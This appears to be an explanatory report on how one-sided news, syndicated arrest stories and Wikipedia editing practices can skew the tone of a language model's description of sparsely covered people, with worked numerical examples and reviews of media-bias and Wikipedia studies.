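# How skewed source coverage shapes a language model's view of a person

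## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing one word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to ask about other people, such as a job applicant, a landlord, or a candidate for the town council. The model's training text includes work by thousands of writers who disagree with one another about a president or a film star, but it contains very little about most people, and a single writer may have produced most of what there is. In this report, a sparsely covered person is someone with few independent documents about them in the training text or on the web.

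If one writer produced most of what exists about a person, does a language model adopt that writer's view? A chatbot might describe the person much as the writer would, critically if the writer was a critic and effusively if the writer was an admirer. Readers of a critic's blog at least know whose blog it is, but a chatbot's summary has an even tone and often names no author.

The journalist Kevin Roose believes that something like this happened to him. He published an account of a strange conversation with Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and many outlets covered the story. Afterwards, Longreads recounts, chatbots answered questions about Roose coolly and sometimes with open hostility. He thinks the systems had learned to associate his name with Sydney's demise. That may be right, but an anecdote can't show what the same models would have written without the coverage.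 Roose's fame and the number of outlets involved also make his case different from that of a person with one dominant critic.

### How text reaches an answer

Text about a person gets into a model's answer either through training, which has two main stages, or through a web search when someone asks the question.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random, but they improve over millions of sentences. The model keeps associations from the documents rather than copies of them, so if a name often appears near the word "disgraced", similar words become more likely to follow that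 name. Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes that it does not look for information about particular individuals when it gathers text, but that names and biographical details come in incidentally. Both companies also describe removing duplicated text, which may reduce ten reprints of one hostile article to one but leave in ten differently worded articles by the same critic.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Human reviewers rate the model's responses, developers supply examples of good ones, and further training makes good responses more likely. This stage sets the model's manner, including how often it hedges and what it refuses to discuss.

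Retrieval needs no training on the person. The system fetches documents, usually from the web, and gives them to the model as it answers. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, may send narrower queries after seeing the first results, and ranks what it finds by several factors. Retrieval may well matter most for people with little coverage. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT's responses may include personal information about people who appear multiple times on the public internet, such as public figures. If someone appears in only twenty documents, the model could learn almost nothing about them in training, but one critic could still have written their whole first page of search results.

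### Stance, tone and coverage

Evaluative stance is how favourably or unfavourably a model portrays or rates a person across many prompts and samples. A single reply isn't enough to establish it, because the same question can yield different answers. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) shows one way to measure it. Models wrote texts about 290 politically aligned public figures, and another model, GPT-4o mini, scored the sentiment of each text as −1, 0 or +1. A model used for scoring in this way is called an LLM judge. The average scores were higher for left-of-centre figures than for right-of-centre ones. The figures were presidents, senators, governors and the like, so the result is much less likely than the method to apply to a town official.

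A text's tone is a score, here from −1 to +1, for how positive or negative the text is toward a named person. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) used the same range on 8,358 Albanian news articles and averaged the scores by person and by outlet to compare how outlets treat the same public figure. But they scored the sentiment of each article as a whole and gave that score to everyone named in it. A mayor named in a report on a fatal flood would probably score badly even if the report praised the mayor's rescue effort.

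Pass-through links tone and stance. It is how much a model's tone toward a person changes when the tone of the sources changes by one unit. At a pass-through of 1 the model reproduces the whole change, and at 0 it reproduces none. Pass-through is easy to confuse with correlation, which measures how consistently two things change together, not how much one changes with the other. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances of training documents and the stances of models on policy issues. A model that halved the strength of every opinion would show the same correlation as one that copied them. The result also covers policies rather than people, so it may not apply to a model's view of a person.

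Coverage skew is an imbalance in who writes about a person, how much they write, which facts they select or what tone they take. Media researchers have long used similar categories. In a review of 59 studies of presidential elections, summarised in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021), D'Alessio and Allen distinguished the choice of stories, the amount of coverage each side gets and the opinions that journalists add. Coverage skew exists before any developer collects or processes the text. In *Biases in Large Language Models*, Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023) use the term data selection bias for the systematic error caused by choosing some training texts over others, and point out that a model trained on the entire web would still show bias.

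Who writes about a person seems to affect a model's view of them even when they are long dead. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that models were more likely to credit a nation's own claimants when asked in that nation's language. This advantage remained after accounting for the length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in that language. The study had no data on the language mix of the training text, so the mechanism remains unknown.

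The long tail is the large number of people and things that are each mentioned rarely. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that researchers have no single agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. *TailNLG* (2026) counts claims in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and defines the head as the top 20% of entities, which hold 80% of the claims, and the tail as the rest. This cutoff is convenient, but it does not measure how varied the sources on a person are, since someone can have a full database entry and only one biographer.

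Models learn rare facts less well. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's numbers to fit the current text, so a rare fact gets few adjustments, and later text can overwrite them. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English Wikipedia, which has more than 7 million distinct entities. The models answered 7.4% of test questions correctly overall, but 66% when the two entities in the question often appeared together in the text. Badhe and colleagues write that when a fact is missing, models frequently produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported.

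### Slant and deserved criticism

A hostile portrayal can contain a false fact, such as a reported conviction when the court acquitted. It can also mislead using only true facts, as when the writer describes the one audit that found missing receipts and leaves out the nine that found nothing. Or the selection may be fair but the wording loaded, as when the writer calls a plan a "scheme" or a routine statement an "admission". Court records can settle whether there was a conviction, but only someone who knows about the other nine audits can notice that they are missing.

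Unrepresentative selection may be a more common problem in news than slanted wording. For *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) collected articles on 100 events from Fox News, *The New York Times* and *Huffington Post*, and had annotators mark every passage likely to sway a reader's feelings about a main figure. Of the 1,727 marked passages, 72.3% worked through the choice of information and the rest through wording. Nearly half of the informational passages were quotations, which let a reporter keep a neutral voice while repeating someone else's insults. A local blog may well have a different mix, perhaps with more slanted wording.

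Slant is a systematic difference between a portrayal and what a balanced account of the same facts would give. It includes the selection of facts and the wording, but not false facts, which are a separate failure. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) illustrates slant with two reports based on the same facts about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News began by reporting that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. Al Jazeera began by reporting that commanders had no proof of that number and that the only corpses at the hospital were those of civilians.

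On this definition a portrayal can be very negative without being slanted. If an official took bribes, a balanced account of the official is damning, and a cheerful paragraph from a model would be slanted. So a low tone score is not enough to establish slant. We also need some idea of what a balanced account would look like, and people are bad at judging that. Fan and colleagues found that their annotators sometimes marked a true fact as negative bias because they disliked it. A liberal annotator might do this with a politician's support for an anti-abortion law. Discussing the passages with a second annotator helped them reread the articles more neutrally. Annotators also disagreed over whether a detail was relevant background or a slanted aside, which they settled by checking the other two articles on the event. If another outlet had included the same detail, it was probably relevant. For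 a person with little coverage, there is often no other article to check.

Measurements of media bias depend on how it is defined, and *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) criticizes the field for having no precise and unified definition. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people and four language models to rate 300 news articles on a six-point scale under different definitions. The human ratings for "linguistic bias" averaged 3.77 when the term meant biased word choice, but 2.97 for the same articles when it meant demeaning labels. The models' ratings shifted by roughly 1.3 to 4 times as much as the human ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to ask an LLM judge how biased a text is without defining bias.

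### A worked example

In this invented example, a local official is the subject of 20 documents. One critic wrote 14 of them, each with a tone of −0.8. Six other authors wrote one document apiece, each with a tone of +0.2.

Averaging over documents gives

(14 × −0.8 + 6 × 0.2) / 20 = (−11.2 + 1.2) / 20 = −0.50.

Averaging over authors, with each author counted once, gives

(−0.8 + 6 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.4 / 7 ≈ +0.06.

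The same documents make the official look bad when averaged by document and slightly good when averaged by author, because the two methods give the critic different weights. If the critic's weight is w, the average tone is −0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 − w, which is negative when w exceeds 0.2. Counting documents gives the critic a weight of 14/20, or 0.7, while counting authors gives 1/7, or about 0.14. Two articles by the critic would have been enough to make the document average negative, since a weight of 2/8 gives −0.05. If another 1,000 authors had each written one document at +0.2, the critic's fourteen articles would have lowered the document average only to about +0.19.

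Source concentration is the degree to which a few authors or outlets account for the text about a person. One can measure it with the effective number of sources, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament. Here the critic's share is 0.7 and each of the other six authors has 0.05, so N = 1 / (0.49 + 6 × 0.0025) = 1 / 0.505 ≈ 2. Seven people wrote about the official, but the text is as concentrated as if two people had written equal halves. Even two may be too high, because the formula takes no account of whether the authors worked independently. If the six took their facts from the critic, the number of independent sources is closer to one. Similarly, in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, adding outlets can leave bias unchanged if the same owner controls them all.

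Pretraining does not give each author equal weight, so −0.50 is the more natural first guess at what a model absorbs, though it is only a guess. With so few documents, the model may fall back on what it has learned about local officials in general, an effect that a shrinkage model can describe. Retrieval could produce a harsher result than either average. If the critic wrote all of the top five search results, the model reads text with a tone of −0.8.

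Whether +0.06, the average that weights each author equally, is fairer than the lower document average depends on what the authors investigated and how well they support their claims. Suppose the critic is the only reporter who attends council meetings, and the fourteen articles document, contract by contract, how the official steered public money to a cousin. The other six authors covered events such as a ribbon-cutting and a charity run, and never looked at a contract. Equal weighting would then give too little weight to the only author who examined the contracts. If instead the critic lost a bid for council work and has repeated one unsupported accusation fourteen times, the document average is badly unfair, and even a one-seventh weight may be more than the critic deserves.

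The tone scores and the effective number are identical in both stories. Distinguishing them requires council minutes, court records, the official's reply, or a second reporter who checks. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts less slant where independent evidence or a competing outlet can expose a distorted report, and an official with one regular chronicler may have neither safeguard. High concentration is therefore a reason to worry that nobody would have caught a slanted account, but it doesn't show that this account is slanted.

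### From the writer to the answer

Between the critic's keyboard and a stranger's question to a chatbot lie several steps, and the critic's slant can weaken or grow at each of them:

1. Reporters, bloggers and rivals decide whether to write about a person, and what to put in.
2. Wikipedia editors, if the person has a biography there, draw on that coverage and pass its slant on or dilute it.
3. Developers gather text for pretraining, from which the model may learn something about the person or so little that it invents the rest.
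4. The tone of the training text moves the model's evaluative stance, by an amount that the pass-through expresses.
5. Post-training alters that stance, or covers it with hedges and refusals.
6. When the chatbot searches the web, the ranking of pages determines which writers' text the model has in front of it.

The person described may then try to get the portrayal corrected, and will need to know which step produced it. Complaining about the training data won't help much if the answer came from search results. To identify the step, a test must change one writer's tone or share of the coverage while keeping the underlying facts the same.

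## How news coverage of a person becomes one-sided

Before a newspaper prints a story about a person, an editor decides that the person is worth covering, and a reporter decides which facts to include and how to word them. Any of these decisions can make the coverage one-sided.

### Three forms of media bias

D'Alessio and Allen's *Media bias in presidential elections* (2000), the review of election studies mentioned earlier, divides bias into gatekeeping bias (which stories appear), coverage bias (how much coverage each party gets) and statement bias (how favourable the coverage is). These categories assume two rival parties, so they need some adapting for a single person. *One Bias Fits All?*, by Eberl, Boomgaarden and Wagner, uses a version that fits individuals better: visibility bias (how prominent a politician is in the news), agenda bias (whether the coverage deals with the issues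 the politician's party wants to discuss) and tonality bias (how the coverage evaluates the politician).

A town councillor might spend ten years improving the flood defences and once pay a tax bill late. If the local paper reports the late payment but not the flood defences, anyone who looks up the councillor will read only about the tax bill, even though the article is accurate and neutrally worded.

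Tone is the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can score the published text. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) calls gatekeeping bias infeasible to measure, since researchers have no information about the stories that editors rejected. That is a little too pessimistic, because if four newspapers report an event and a fifth doesn't, the fifth newspaper's editors probably could have reported it. But this comparison needs several outlets. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) examines only statement bias in the political reporting of Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site, partly because the other two forms are hard to measure with a single outlet. The same difficulty arises when only one local newspaper covers a person.

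Another approach is to find a record of what the newspaper could have printed. Eberl, Wagner and Boomgaarden (2016), in *Are Perceptions of Candidate Traits Shaped by the Media?*, compared 2,680 pieces of newspaper coverage from the 2013 Austrian election campaign with 1,794 party press releases, which indicate what the parties wanted to talk about. They also surveyed 927 voters in three waves. Both tone and the choice of issues substantially affected how voters rated candidates' political traits, such as competence. The effects on traits like likability were less clear. Visibility had no direct effect, though it altered the effect of tone. So the choice of topics can change readers' opinions of a person, and a test that scores only tone will miss this effect. For the councillor, the council's minutes could serve the same purpose as the press releases.

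D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers overall and almost none in newsmagazines. Network television had coverage and statement biases, but they were probably too small to matter. These results are reassuring about the industry as a whole, but individual newspapers can still be biased. If one paper favours Democrats and another favours Republicans by the same amount, their average bias is zero, but the readers of each still get a one-sided account.

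### Scandals in the other party

In *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals*, Puglisi and Snyder (2010) compared how newspapers covered 32 financial scandals from 1997 to 2007. Thirteen involved Democrats and 19 involved Republicans, most of them members of Congress or governors. They chose the cases from official investigations, because a list drawn from the news would already have reflected editors' preferences. Then they searched the archives of 213 newspapers for articles that contained the politician's name and a word such as "indict", "bribe" or "corrupt", and divided the count by the paper's total number of articles. They measured each paper's politics by its candidate endorsements, adjusted for incumbency and the candidates' experience.

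Newspapers that tended to endorse Democrats gave relatively more coverage to Republican scandals, while those that tended to endorse Republicans gave relatively more to Democratic scandals. An increase of one standard deviation in a paper's tendency to endorse Democrats, roughly the distance from the *Chicago Tribune* to the *Denver Post*, was associated with a 26% increase in coverage of Republican scandals relative to Democratic ones. If an evenly balanced paper ran 100 articles on each of two scandals, one in each party, a paper one standard deviation more Democratic would run about 113 on the Republican scandal and 87 on the Democratic one. The effect was about as large in news articles as in editorials.

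All of those articles could be accurate. One of the politicians was Randy Cunningham, a Republican congressman convicted of soliciting and accepting bribes, and a fair account of him would be very negative. The skew is in how often readers hear about him compared with a Democrat who did something similar. Puglisi and Snyder measured only these relative differences, so they can't say which newspaper gave Cunningham the right amount of attention. They also make no causal claim, because they had no experiment that changed only a newspaper's politics.

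Readers' politics seemed to matter too, but only for local scandals. Papers in Democratic areas gave more coverage to scandals involving Republicans from their own state or district, and papers in Republican areas did the same with Democrats. A local official could therefore face both a hostile editor and hostile readers. Puglisi and Snyder suspect that bias is greater for low-level officials, whose scandals editors can more easily ignore, but they did not test this.

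### Attention, tone and fame

Party is only one influence on who gets into the news. Eran Shor and several co-authors have studied gender in three large projects, using Lydia, a program that finds people's names in news text and counts how often each appears.

*A Paper Ceiling* (Shor, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2015) reports nearly five mentions of men for each mention of a woman in its largest set of newspapers. In a separate set of 13 American newspapers with older archives, the ratio was still almost three to one in 2008. By then, the people those 13 papers rarely mentioned included nearly as many women as men, but almost everyone with thousands of mentions was a man. About 1% of the names received 40% of the coverage, so the most-mentioned people largely determined the overall ratio.

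Shor and colleagues conclude that newspapers mention men more often than women mostly because of who holds prominent positions. If reporters write mainly about senators, chief executives and professional athletes, and most of those are men, they will mention men far more often even if they have no preference for men. Women's share of mentions was about nine percentage points higher in newspaper sections with a female editor, but women edited 60% of the entertainment sections in the sample and only 3% of the sports sections. The difference disappeared when the researchers took the type of section into account.

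In *A Large-Scale Test of Gender Bias in the Media* (2019), Shor, van de Rijt and Fotouhi tried to rule out this explanation. They took names from Wikipedia's lists of people in various occupations and matched each woman with a man of similar age in the same field, making 10,470 pairs. The median woman had 301 newspaper mentions a year and the median man had 385. The researchers measured public interest by views of each person's Wikipedia page, and the median woman had more views than the median man, 1,083 a month against 690. They then matched people on page views too, pairing Senator Susan Collins with Senator Lindsey Graham, for example. In these pairs the median woman had 300 mentions a year and the median man had 826.

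Female judges and basketball players were exceptions, receiving more coverage than the men they were matched with, and there was no significant difference in sports overall. Page views are an imperfect measure, because people look someone up after reading about them in the news. Shor and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since matching on views partly matches on coverage. That seems right, although page views may also reflect interests newspapers don't try to serve, such as curiosity about an actor's age. Everyone in the sample was well known enough to be on Wikipedia, so the gap may not exist among people with little coverage. The near-equal numbers of rarely mentioned men and women in the 13 newspapers suggest it may be much smaller there.

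The third project, *Women who break the glass ceiling get a “paper cut”* by Shor, van de Rijt and Kulkarni, analysed the tone of coverage for about 14 million names in 1,323 American newspapers from 2004 to 2009. Lydia counted the positive and negative adjectives that appeared in the same sentence as a name and gave each person a score from −1 to +1. This method is crude. For instance, "offensive" was among the forty most common adjectives for men but not for women, perhaps because football teams have offensive coordinators. Averaging over many mentions removes random errors, but not errors that affect one group more than the other.

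Coverage of women was more positive overall than coverage of men. The advantage was clear among people with one to ten mentions a year, shrank as mentions increased, and reversed among the most famous people, who had around a million mentions. The average tone of men's coverage hardly changed with fame. In a smaller sample of 42,862 people with Wikipedia entries, women's advantage was about 0.15 at a single mention and fell by about 0.03 for each tenfold increase, so it would reach zero at roughly 100,000 mentions. Adjusting for occupation lowers that point to about 10,000.

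In the sample of 14 million names, average tone was positive at every level of fame. These results are evidence that newspapers are not generally harsher to people they seldom mention, though they compare obscure people with famous ones and do not follow anyone from obscurity to fame. For someone with little coverage, the more likely problem is that a single article, good or bad, makes up most of it.

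Shor and colleagues conclude that journalists hold famous women to a double standard. They tested another explanation, that famous women might get worse coverage because worse things happen to them. Companies in trouble may be more willing to appoint a female chief executive, for example, which would give reporters more failures to write about. If the newspapers were only reflecting events, famous women's Wikipedia biographies should also have been less positive than men's. The researchers scored the biographies of the same people and found that women's were more positive than men's at every level of fame.

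Comparing news with a second account of the same lives is a good way to separate slant from deserved criticism, but Wikipedia is a weak benchmark. Its editors draw on the news, as Shor and colleagues acknowledge, so newspaper slant can reach the biographies too. The researchers argue that this would hide media bias rather than create a false appearance of it. A biography also covers a whole life, whereas the newspapers in the study covered six years. A woman whose career went badly wrong in 2007 could have terrible press from those years and a mostly admiring biography without any double standard.

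### Arrests without outcomes

Some people appear in the news only once, when the police arrest them. Sophie Haigney, who covered breaking news for an outlet in the San Francisco Bay Area, told Columbia Journalism Review that the most she could hope for on deadline was a name, an age, a charge and a quote from law enforcement. Wenger and Dailey (2014) analysed crime and justice stories in several American newspapers and found that the papers overwhelmingly treated crimes as separate incidents, without much context, and that 65% of the stories cited just one source.

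News outlets often report an arrest but not how the case ends. John Daniszewski, the vice president for standards at the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, explains in *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories* that AP usually does not report the outcome of such cases. Prosecutors often drop or reduce the charges, and AP may not know that they did. Poynter (2021) describes the same problem at local outlets, which often lack the staff to follow a case after the arrest. These are credible accounts by journalists of their own trade, but they don't establish what share of arrests gets no follow-up story.

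An arrest report can be accurate and fair on the day it appears. If prosecutors drop the charge a month later and no newspaper reports it, every sentence in the article is still true, but the coverage is now slanted against the suspect, even though nobody intended it. A missing follow-up can also work in the suspect's favour. If the investigation uncovers ten more victims and the case ends in a long prison sentence, a brief report of the original arrest greatly understates what the suspect did. Readers can't tell from the article which of these happened, but they can find out from the court file.

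The Associated Press announced in June 2021 that it would stop naming suspects in minor crime stories. The policy protects people arrested after that, but newsrooms still have to decide what to do about stories already online.

### One author in forty newspapers

News agencies also make copies of stories. AP distributes its stories to many other outlets, and Daniszewski writes that it has sometimes picked up odd crime stories from its member newspapers. A few sentences by one local reporter could therefore appear in newspapers across the country. Daniszewski adds that this wide distribution can make it hard for the suspects to find a job or move on with their lives.

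Suppose that forty newspapers print the same brief about an arrest, with a tone of −0.6. Later the local paper alone reports that prosecutors dropped the charge, in an article with a tone of +0.2. The average over all 41 articles is

(40 × −0.6 + 0.2) / 41 ≈ −0.58,

while the average over the two distinct texts is

(−0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.2.

The effective number of sources also depends on what counts as a source. For the arrest, it is 40 if each of the forty newspapers counts, since their shares are equal, and 1 if the author counts instead. The second figure is better because the other 39 newspapers probably did no reporting of their own. But a reader who finds the story in forty places could easily mistake it for forty confirmations. Governments produce this effect on purpose when they give many newspapers the same script.

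Removing duplicates from the training text may not fully solve this, because some newspapers shorten agency stories or give them new headlines, and the altered copies may survive.

Syndication may also distort studies of fame. Shor and colleagues measure fame by the number of mentions. If each reprint counts as a new mention, a man in one widely reprinted arrest story looks more famous than a woman the local paper has covered in five separate articles.

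### From averages to one person

These averages cannot show that the coverage of a particular person is slanted. In the sample of 42,862 people, coverage of women was on average 0.08 more positive in tone than coverage of men, but the standard deviation across individuals was 0.48, six times as large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would have more positive coverage than a randomly chosen man only about 55% of the time. Gender and fame together explained about 1% of the variation in tone. Adding six broad occupational groups, including criminals, raised this to 9%. The remaining 91% must include what people did, what happened to them, who wrote about them and errors in the scoring.

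Scores for rarely mentioned people are especially unreliable because one person's score may depend on a single adjective. Lydia's method gives the maximum score of +1 to someone described with one positive adjective and no negative ones. An average over a million rarely mentioned people can still be very precise.

The partisan effect is also hard to detect in a single case. If a small newspaper would normally run four articles about an official's scandal, a 13% increase adds half an article, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But a small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect in one case. An editor with a personal grudge might run fourteen articles, and that would barely change the average in a study of 213 newspapers.

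Group averages are still a useful starting point. If a newspaper regularly endorses the official's opponents, a reader can reasonably be slightly more suspicious of how much attention it gives to the official's failings. After that, the evidence has to be about the official. A reader could check how the same newspaper treated another official who did much the same thing, or whether it reported the outcome of an investigation as well as its beginning. For the councillor with the late tax bill, the tax record would confirm the story, and the council's minutes would show the ten years of work on flood defences that the paper never mentioned.

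## How Wikipedia biographies pass on or dilute slant

Suppose the councillor with the late tax bill has a Wikipedia biography. Its editors can cite the newspaper's report about the tax bill, but they can't normally rely on the council's minutes, because Wikipedia's rules restrict the use of public records about living people. If the newspaper never mentioned the flood defences, the biography may not mention them either, even if the editors are fair.

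A slanted biography can also affect people who never open Wikipedia, because most commercial language models are trained on Wikipedia's text (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025, *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*).

### How editors make a biography

A person must be notable to have a Wikipedia article. According to Wikipedia's essay on notability vs. prominence, which is volunteer advice rather than official policy, a person is notable if enough independent, reliable sources exist to justify an article. Many people with little coverage will therefore have no biography, though other articles may mention them.

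Wikipedia editors must base an article on published sources rather than their own research. The "neutral point of view" rule also requires them to represent all the significant views in reliable sources, fairly and in proportion to their prominence, a principle called due weight. If nine reliable sources praise a mayor's budget and one attacks it, the praise should get most of the space.

Wikipedia applies stricter rules to living people. The 2024 version of its biographies of living persons policy requires editors to immediately remove any contentious claim that is unsourced or poorly sourced, whether it is flattering or damaging. Editors may never cite a personal blog about someone unless that person wrote it. They also may not use court records or other public documents to support a claim, though they can sometimes cite such a record to supplement a reliable source that has already discussed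 the record. An avowed rival of the person should not edit the biography.

The policy also protects people with little coverage. Editors should generally not write a biography of a low-profile person known for one minor event. They should also think hard before reporting a criminal accusation against someone who is not a public figure, unless a court has convicted them.

These rules would probably keep the suspect whose arrest appeared in forty newspapers out of Wikipedia. If the arrest got into an article anyway, and no newspaper reported that prosecutors later dropped the charge, an editor could remove the accusation but couldn't add the outcome using the court file alone. Volunteers also have to notice a violation before they can fix it, which may take longer on a page few people read.

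### Neutral summaries of one-sided sources

The 2025 guidance, written mostly by staff at the Wikimedia Foundation (the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia), describes the neutrality rule as being about "impartial summaries, not impartial content". If the reliable sources on someone are mostly negative, a proper summary of them will be mostly negative too. A biased source can still count as reliable if it gets its facts right.

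Johnson and colleagues divide neutrality into tone and due weight. An editor can fix the tone just by rewording the text, for example by changing "scheme" to "plan". To fix the weight, the editor needs to know what the sources left out and find another reliable source that reported it.

The sourcing rules can have a large effect on a person with one dominant critic. The official in the earlier invented example had 14 documents by one critic (tone −0.8) and six by other authors (+0.2), for an average of −0.50. If the critic publishes on a personal blog, editors must ignore all 14 documents, and the average of what remains is +0.2. But if the critic writes for the local newspaper, and four of the other six documents are posts on personal blogs, editors can use 16 documents with an average tone of

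(14 × −0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 16 = −10.8 / 16 ≈ −0.68.

So the same rule can remove a critic's influence or increase it, depending on where the critic publishes, regardless of whether the critic is right. If the blogger is the only person who has read the official's contracts, a positive biography based on the remaining six documents is slanted in the official's favour.

The biography's tone score would probably be higher than −0.68, because editors would tone down the wording. It might contain six calm sentences about the contracts and one about a charity run, and score close to zero even though the critic had in effect chosen most of the facts. In the news articles that Fan and colleagues studied, most slant came from the choice of information. If biographies are similar, rewording alone may leave most of the slant in place.

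Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has become one of its critics, contrasts today's neutrality rule with his own draft from 2002. The draft told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without implying that any side was correct. The current rule covers significant views that reliable sources have published. The change makes little difference to a president, whose supporters and opponents both get into the newspapers, but it could matter a lot to an official whose side no newspaper printed. The policy on living people helps here, since editors should report a person's denial of an allegation and can cite what people publish about themselves. But they can't use such material for claims about anyone else, so the official's own website could support a denial but not an accusation that a critic has a grudge.

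### Many editors or few

A biography with many editors may be less slanted, because people who disagree can correct one another. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) studied this by comparing 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with articles on the same topics in *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which relies on experts. Both sets dated from the same day in June 2012.

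Greenstein and Zhu's slant index uses 1,000 phrases that were more typical of one party in Congress than the other. Republicans tended to say "death tax", for instance, while Democrats preferred "estate tax". An article scores below zero if its phrases lean Democratic and above zero if they lean Republican. Greenstein and Zhu call the distance from zero the article's bias, so two articles that score −0.3 and +0.3 have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.3. The index is narrower than slant in the sense of a departure from a balanced account, because an article that called a senator a crook could still score as neutral if it used none of the partisan phrases.

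| | Wikipedia | *Britannica* |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant, all articles | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average bias, all articles | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Average length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Average slant, 438 articles on American politicians | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average bias, the same 438 articles | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Wikipedia's articles were more biased overall than *Britannica*'s, largely because they were longer and had more room for partisan phrases. Adjusting for length reduced the gap in bias from 0.074 to 0.023, and per word Wikipedia was slightly less biased. For politicians, the average slant was the same in both encyclopedias, although Wikipedia's individual articles were further from zero.

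Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, after adjusting for length and for the bias of the matching *Britannica* article. The average article had 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors, which they conclude was not enough to eliminate the bias. This is a correlation, and heavily revised articles may differ in other ways, but there is a plausible mechanism. Johnson and colleagues summarise later research in which slanted articles attracted editors with opposing views, the most biased contributors dropped out and others became more moderate. A biography that only one person cares about may never attract an editor with an opposing view.

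A biography with 20 revisions has about 6.6 fewer doublings of revisions than the average article, which would add about 0.07 to its expected bias. If it is only 250 words long, it also has about four fewer doublings of length, which lower the expected bias by 0.02 each, or 0.08 in total. The two effects roughly cancel, but this doesn't mean that the biography is fair, because an article that short contains too few partisan phrases of any kind for the index to measure much.

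No study seems to have directly examined slant in biographies that one editor dominates. The nearest evidence is that the average number of revisions per contributor had no clear effect on bias in Greenstein and Zhu's data. However, this average is a poor measure of dominance. It is five whether 20 editors make five revisions each or one editor makes 81 and 19 others make one each. The effective number of editors, calculated from their shares of the revisions, is 20 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

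A few people can write most of a Wikipedia article even when many contribute. Greenstein and Zhu cite Gerald Kane's study of the article on the 2007 Virginia Tech massacre, in which the top 10% of contributors wrote more than 60% of the content. Many others were at least watching that article, but a few people could write most of a small biography without that scrutiny.

### Which facts survive

More attention from editors doesn't always make an article more balanced. Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, ran experiments on the Wikipedia pages of all 100 serving US senators. For each senator, research assistants found one positive and one negative fact that were true, came from a reputable news source and were missing from the page. The researchers randomly chose which of the two to add, then measured how long it lasted.

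Negative facts were 36% more likely than positive ones to disappear within 12 hours, and 29% more likely within three days. Adding a citation helped facts survive but did not remove the difference. Survey respondents later rated the positive and negative facts as equally relevant, so relevance is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that editing can introduce slant, in this case favouring the senators, that was not in the sources.

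Kalla and Aronow repeated the test on 151 former senators, some of them dead, and found no significant difference between positive and negative facts. The policy on living people can't fully explain the earlier result, because it covers living former senators too. Editors may apply it more strictly to serving senators, however. The experiments don't show who removed the facts or why. Serving senators have staff, supporters and worried volunteers who might watch their pages, while a sparsely covered person probably has few or none. On such a person's page, a well-sourced negative fact might last as long as a positive one, but misleading facts of either kind might last too.

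### Tone toward politicians

The best-known recent claim of political bias in Wikipedia comes from *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado took 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly the names of politicians, journalists and organisations, and found paragraphs containing them across English Wikipedia, not only in the politicians' own biographies. Rozado then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to score a sample of up to about 200 paragraphs per term as negative, neutral or positive toward the person or group named.

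Right-leaning American politicians, Supreme Court justices and journalists received more negative scores on average than left-leaning ones, a tendency Rozado calls mild to moderate. Prime ministers of Western countries showed a similar pattern, but British members of parliament (MPs) did not. The British result is evidence against the simplest explanation, that Wikipedia editors are harsh to right-wing politicians everywhere. It may also be more relevant to less famous people, because many MPs get only modest coverage. However, other differences between British and American politics could explain the result, and Rozado suggests that lower polarisation in Britain may be one of them.

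Bayer reviewed Rozado's report in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps*, published in a newspaper that Wikipedia volunteers produce. Bayer objects mainly to Rozado's baseline, which treats equal average tone for left and right as neutral. Wikipedia's rule is that editors should reflect reliable sources, and those sources may be more negative about one side, perhaps with good reason. Rozado did not adjust for what politicians had done, so a lower tone score is not in itself evidence of slant. Scores can also differ widely between politicians with similar politics. Tony Abbott had the most negative average among the Western leaders and Scott Morrison had one of the most positive, though both were Australian prime ministers from the same centre-right party.

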